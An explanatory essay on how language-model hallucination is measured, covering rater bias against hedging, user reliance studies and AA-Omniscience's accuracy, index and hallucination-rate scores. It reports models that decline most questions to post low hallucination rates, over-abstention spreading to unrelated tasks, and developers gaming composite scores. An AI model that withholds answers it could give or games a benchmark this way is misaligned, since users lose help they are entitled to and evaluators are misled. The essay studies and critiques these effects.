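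In the underlying data, the bias against hedging was much smaller. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They may have rejected some of the hedged texts for errors rather than for hedging. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their confidence, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, while answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time.

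Training on human feedback seems to push models toward expressing certainty. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models and found that they hedged more often than they expressed certainty before this training, but expressed certainty more often than they hedged afterwards. Later models may differ, since developers can change the data and the instructions to raters.

### What readers rely on

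People may make good use of a hedge even if they dislike it. To measure reliance, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the start of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants never saw the answer, so they had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when he expressed certainty, and about as often when he made a plain statement. When he hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A plain statement therefore sounds certain even though it doesn't indicate any level of confidence. Hedging probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use, where readers also see the answer and may have some idea whether it is right.

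In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants read complete answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a GPT-4o model and estimate the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so it contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations mostly failed to convey.

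The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave just the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affects trust as if it doesn't. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

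Participants trusted answers worded "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. To simulate a model whose hedges match its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two matched. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

A number can mislead readers if the model is overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions, saw a model's answers and then answered again. These are the averages before and after:

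| What people saw | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| Model's answer and stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

Both groups became more accurate, but their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Among people who also saw the model's stated confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 points to nearly 15. Seeing the model's confidence made them much surer of their answers than the other group, but hardly more accurate.

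### Whether people end up with the right answer

In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to choose an answer themselves after reading the model's. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence had improved people's estimates of whether the model was right, but it didn't make their own final choices more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants had only the model's reply and their own knowledge to rely on, and most weren't experts in the subjects. A hedge could alert them to a doubtful answer but couldn't help them find the correct one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

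In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with replies from a fictional AI search engine and some without. Replies that began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

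A more specific warning can help. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used an AI search tool to choose between cars. On two routine tasks, the tool was mostly reliable, and highlighting its confidence made little difference. On a harder task, the tool's first reply contained unreliable figures, with errors like listing a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it was measured with the seats up. Without highlighting, 26% of people made the right choice, compared with 53% when the tool highlighted low-confidence information and 58% when it highlighted both high- and low-confidence information.

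The groups were small, apparently around 40 people each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the highlighting showed shoppers a particular figure they could check, whereas "I am not sure" in front of an exam answer gave Steyvers and colleagues' participants nothing to act on. For Edda Korvin's biography, this suggests hedging the birth date rather than warning generally that some details may be wrong.

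### Would a chatbot that admits ignorance lose its users?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in a 2025 essay in The Conversation that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. A company that made its chatbot more honest could then lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot kept guessing.

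Studies of raters support part of this argument. They show that raters penalize refusals heavily and often miss errors, which gives a confident guess an advantage in a quick comparison. Yaniv and Foster gave a general reason in 1997: listeners reward informativeness immediately but can reward accuracy only once they learn the truth.

The 30% figure is weaker. Xing based it on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of uncertain facts in training data, but the share of such facts in the data isn't the same as their share in people's questions. A chatbot could abstain on most questions about obscure people's birthdays and still answer nearly everything a typical user asks. Abstention rates on SimpleQA don't show how often a chatbot would abstain in everyday use either, because SimpleQA's questions are harder.

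What users prefer also depends on the stakes. Gong and colleagues note that in brainstorming and creative writing, people often accept some factual risk in return for richer content. Xing makes an exception for uses where errors are expensive. A product for lawyers might therefore gain customers by abstaining more, even if a general chatbot would lose them.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues instead that ChatGPT would be far more valuable if users could count on it to be truthful or admit ignorance. The commercial effect of admitting ignorance depends largely on whether users discover a model's errors and how they react to them.

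Zhou and colleagues tested a small version of this in a 50-round game. In each round, players saw Marvin's complete answer, decided whether to rely on it, and then learned whether they had decided correctly. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. The game had three versions, with 25 players in each. In two versions, Marvin used misleading wording five times in the first 20 rounds and reliable wording after that. The table shows how often players made the right decision.

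| Version | Rounds with misleading wording | Rounds with reliable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wording always reliable | | 97% |
| Five wrong answers stated with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers hedged | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedging did more damage than confident errors at first, but players recovered fully once it stopped. Players who had seen confident errors did not recover in the remaining rounds. They also became more likely to rely on hedged answers, even though every hedged answer in their version was wrong. A few confident errors apparently made both Marvin's confident and hedged wording less useful to them.

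This supports the view that overconfidence has a delayed downside, but it doesn't show that users would leave. The players couldn't switch to another agent, and Zhou and colleagues measured their decisions rather than their satisfaction. The game also revealed every error immediately. Someone who reads a false birth date in Korvin's biography may never find out it is wrong, and would then keep trusting the chatbot. A more direct test would let people use a confident and a cautious chatbot for several weeks, show some of them which answers were wrong, and record which chatbot they went back to.

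A developer can also make abstention less frustrating by having the chatbot offer a next step. Gong and colleagues note that people tend to start with the facts they are surest of and add less certain details only when asked. A chatbot could likewise describe Korvin's career, say that it isn't sure when she was born, and offer to search for the date or give its best guess.

But suggesting a next step doesn't make up for withholding information the model could have given. Hosking and colleagues asked Command 52B how to make sloe gin. When instructed to sound uncertain, the model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, explained how ordinary gin is made, and suggested a recipe website or a knowledgeable friend. Without that instruction, it gave a recipe with quantities and steps, though it described sloes as prune plums.

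## Reporting both axes: AA-Omniscience and other two-sided scores

A single score can hide either errors or withheld answers, so the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes three scores for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall.

Jackson and colleagues, who designed the test, had an automated system write 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has one short answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search for the answer, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than getting it wrong. A grading model sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. The three scores are:

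- accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions
- index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all replies that are not right

The index uses an error penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it abstained on.

When the company launched the test in November 2025, a different model led on each score. The table shows results per hundred questions, with the number of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

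| Model | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | Just above 0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | About −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | About −6 | 26% |

Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, narrowly ahead of GPT-5, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score. Jackson and colleagues named Claude 4.5 Haiku the leader on hallucination rate, with the lowest of the four models. But Haiku also had the lowest attempted accuracy of the four, about 42%, and gave more wrong answers than right ones.

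### A percentage of the questions a model didn't get right

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Pro has an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% applies only to the 46 questions in every hundred that the model didn't get right, so it gave about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports both figures but defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which would make the model's right and wrong answers add up to 142%.

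The same conversion works for GPT-5.5, which led on accuracy for a time in 2026 with 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its reported hallucination rate was 86%, which means it gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43 questions per hundred that it didn't answer correctly, or about 37. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 22 points lower, although it had given slightly more wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

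A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose it gives 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones and abstains 40 times, for a rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it gives 70 right answers and still only 10 wrong ones, but its rate rises to 33%.

The rate is useful because it measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of abstaining when it can't give the right one. But an abstention lowers the rate by the same amount whether or not the model could have answered the question.

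### The model with a 1% hallucination rate

In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues started. The model has one billion parameters and comes from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, 65%, and the highest index, 43.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives the model an index of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1%, but no accuracy. Even allowing for rounding, these two scores imply that the model got at most about 1% of the questions right. The hallucination rate means it gave about one wrong answer per hundred questions, and the index means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about one per hundred questions.

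MiniCPM5-1B did this by declining to answer the vast majority of the questions. Artificial Analysis called that the more honest choice, since other models of this size guessed and scored between −70 and −89. The praise is fair because the model rarely gives false answers to expert questions, but it also almost never gives correct ones.

In a public discussion of OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked whether the model's low hallucination rate was a mistake, because it made the model look like an almost ideal tool for retrieving knowledge. The developers replied that a small model can get a low rate by frequently refusing to answer. They said they had not advertised the figure because it had to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy.

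The index has a similar weakness. A program that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues pointed this out but thought the case was rare in practice, since every model they tested had attempted at least 42% of the questions. Those tests did not include MiniCPM5-1B, which came out six months later.

Its larger successor, MiniCPM5-2B, shows a less extreme version of the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and scored −12. Qwen3.5 9B scored −53 because, per hundred questions, it gave 8 more right answers than MiniCPM5-2B but about 49 more wrong ones. MiniCPM5-2B's lead therefore comes entirely from the errors it avoided by declining to answer.

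On a hard test, a model can improve both its index and its hallucination rate by abstaining at random. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 20 right and 80 wrong. If it instead declines half of them at random, it will get about 10 right and 40 wrong. Its index rises from −60 to −30 and its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 44%, but its attempted accuracy stays at 20% because it is no better at recognizing its errors. A developer who reported only the index and hallucination rate could present this as a large reduction in hallucination.

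### Right answers that a model keeps to itself

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes Gemini 3 Pro's leading index score of 13 mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved through a much lower hallucination rate instead. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 55% compared with 56% on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard. At 55% accuracy, halving a hallucination rate of 88% would remove about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions.

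This may be a gain without a loss. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could also have been able to answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and declined to answer some of them. If it could have answered 60% of the questions correctly, it left out 5 right answers per hundred questions, and none of the three scores would show this.

To find out, an evaluator would have to run the model a second time and make it answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience does not include this second run.

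### Gemini 4 Carbon and the 4.2% report

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 4.2% hallucination rate, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Voss probably attributed Argon's rate to Carbon. The 4.2% could also be Carbon's wrong answers divided by all questions, but the published scores put that share slightly higher, between 4.3% and 4.9%.

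Version 1.1, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. In results that predate GPT-6.2 Astra's November release, Carbon led the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The counts below are again per hundred questions, calculated where Artificial Analysis doesn't state them.

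| Model | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | About 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 49 | 2 or more | At most 46 | 4% |

Argon's accuracy is at most about 49%, because a higher accuracy would have put its index score in the top three. Its hallucination rate was lower than Carbon's, but it also gave at least 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions, and perhaps 2 or 3 fewer wrong ones.

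Carbon's own result is much harder to reconcile with the view that a model must give up many right answers to avoid errors. In Yona and colleagues' plot of models from 2025, the models that often abstained gave few right answers and still got many wrong. Carbon answered over 60% of a set of difficult questions, and about 93% of its answers were right. The questions differ from those in the plot, but the gap seems too large for that to explain it.

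The number of right answers Carbon withheld depends on how many questions it could have answered correctly. If it would get 68% right when forced to answer everything, the same as Fable 5.1, then per 100 questions it withheld about 9 right answers, roughly one in seven, to avoid 27 wrong ones. With bell-shaped confidence scores, that result would require an AUROC of about 0.94. Yona and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 in published studies. Carbon would have to get about 78% right when answering everything for its AUROC to fall in that range, ten points more than any model on the leaderboard.

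This calculation ignores partly right answers, and the 68% is a guess. Still, leading models have probably become better at recognizing their own errors, as well as more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues' conjecture that some loss is unavoidable could still be true, since one right answer in seven is still lost. But their estimate that a model must give up half of its right answers to reach a low error rate no longer seems accurate for the best models.

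### From two marks to a whole curve

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, already scored each answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness. "I have no comment" counted as truthful but not informative, so a model couldn't do well on both by declining to answer. However, two separate scores don't determine which of two models ranks higher unless one is ahead on both.

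SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. For a model with C right and X wrong answers out of N questions, it equals 2C/(N + C + X). A model that answers nothing scores 0, which fixes one weakness of the index. But, like F1@K for long answers, the F-score rewards any extra answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, so it can't reflect the preferences of a user who wants only reliable answers.

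To see how much the choice of score matters, consider three invented models that answer the same hundred questions.

| | Guesser | Selective | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 36 | 15 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Abstained | 0 | 54 | 84 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 36% | 15% |
| F-score | 50% | 49% | 26% |
| Index (right − wrong) | 0 | 26 | 14 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 16% | 1% |
| Attempted accuracy | 50% | 78% | 94% |
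| Right − 9 × wrong | −400 | −54 | 6 |
| Right if it has to answer everything | 50 | 40 | 55 |

Guesser has the best accuracy and, narrowly, the best F-score. Selective has the best index score. Cautious has the best hallucination rate, attempted accuracy and score with a penalty of 9. Cautious has the lowest accuracy in the table, although the last row shows that it could give the most right answers, 55. It withholds 40 of them, while Selective withholds 4 of its 40.

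Each model appears at only one confidence threshold, and a developer could change that. If the confidence scores are bell-shaped, the table contains enough information to work out what Selective and Cautious would do at other thresholds:

| Wrong answers allowed | Right answers, Selective | Right answers, Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 15 |
| 13 | 37 | 44 |

Changing the thresholds reverses both earlier rankings. Cautious had the better hallucination rate, but Selective would give more right answers if each were limited to one error. Selective had the better index, but Cautious would score 31 if it answered more freely, which is higher than Selective could score at any threshold. The earlier scores partly measured where each developer had set the threshold. A risk-coverage curve separates that choice from the model's ability.

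### Proposals for better reporting

For this reason, Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve. They advise researchers to measure discrimination instead of calibration, but warn that a summary such as AUROC also hides what a model loses at a particular error rate. Among the invented models, Selective would have an AUROC of about 0.94 and Cautious about 0.84, yet Cautious is better for anyone who can tolerate 13 errors, because it can answer more questions correctly.

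They also want researchers to test whether reducing hallucination makes a model worse in other ways. A model trained to decline obscure questions may become evasive about familiar ones or less helpful with code and creative writing. In an extreme case, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, which nobody would have noticed from the factual questions alone.

Artificial Analysis has adopted part of this approach in its general ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model can no longer earn most of the credit by abstaining, but one that abstained on every question would still get the full 5%, a third of what the test contributes.

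For long answers, the company combines the two axes more strictly in its version of Harvey LAB, a legal test. A document gets credit only if it meets every item on a checklist and contains no material hallucinations. This penalizes both omissions and errors, but it gives a document that misses one minor item the same score as a blank one.

Taken together, the proposals and the experiments suggest that a report on a method for reducing hallucination should include the following:

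| What to report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Right, partly right, wrong and abstained replies | Every score in the comparison above, with any penalty |
| Accuracy when the model has to answer everything | Right answers withheld |
| True and false claims in long answers, before and after | Content lost along with the errors |
| How many of the original true claims survive, and in how much detail | Specific facts replaced by safer or vaguer ones |
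| Win rate against the original model | Answers that are accurate but less useful |
| Right and wrong answers at every confidence threshold | Whether the frontier moved |
| Results on unrelated tasks | Caution that spread too far |

Raw counts also make reporting mistakes easier to catch. One version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, although the rate had been 48% at launch. The most likely explanation is a missing result, which a row of counts would have made obvious.

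### Objections

All this costs money, but the extra cost is modest for short questions. One extra run, in which the model must answer every question and state its confidence, provides both the accuracy without abstention and a full curve. AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions, so two runs would use no more questions than one run of the original test. The curve would depend on stated confidence, which may not be the model's best signal, so the evaluator should also plot the result from the ordinary run, in which the model is allowed to abstain.

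Long answers take more work to evaluate because someone has to check every claim and decide which facts matter. A small developer might reasonably evaluate a hundred of them and report the uncertainty. That would still be more informative than reporting precision on ten thousand answers without counting the true claims.

There is also no agreed penalty for a wrong answer, and any composite score has to include one. Publishing the counts lets readers choose their own. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. Argon is better than Carbon only if the penalty is at least three times the credit. Carbon is the best of the three for any penalty between those two, so readers can agree on it without agreeing on an exact number.

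The most serious objection is that developers can game any composite score. They can raise a negative index by making the model abstain more, or raise an F-score by making it guess whenever it is about 50% sure. Keeping questions secret prevents the cruder tactic of memorizing answers, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to abstain too much. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average score on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, a reassuring sign that models haven't memorized the published answers.

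Separate scores are harder to game together, because a model that lowers its hallucination rate by declining every question will have an accuracy near zero. But a developer or journalist can still quote only the more flattering score. A leaderboard could rank hallucination rates only among models that reach a minimum accuracy, as Voss did with the 45% cut-off. That would exclude MiniCPM5-1B, but also a careful model with an accuracy of 44%, and it would give a developer whose model was just below the cut-off a new reason to make it guess.
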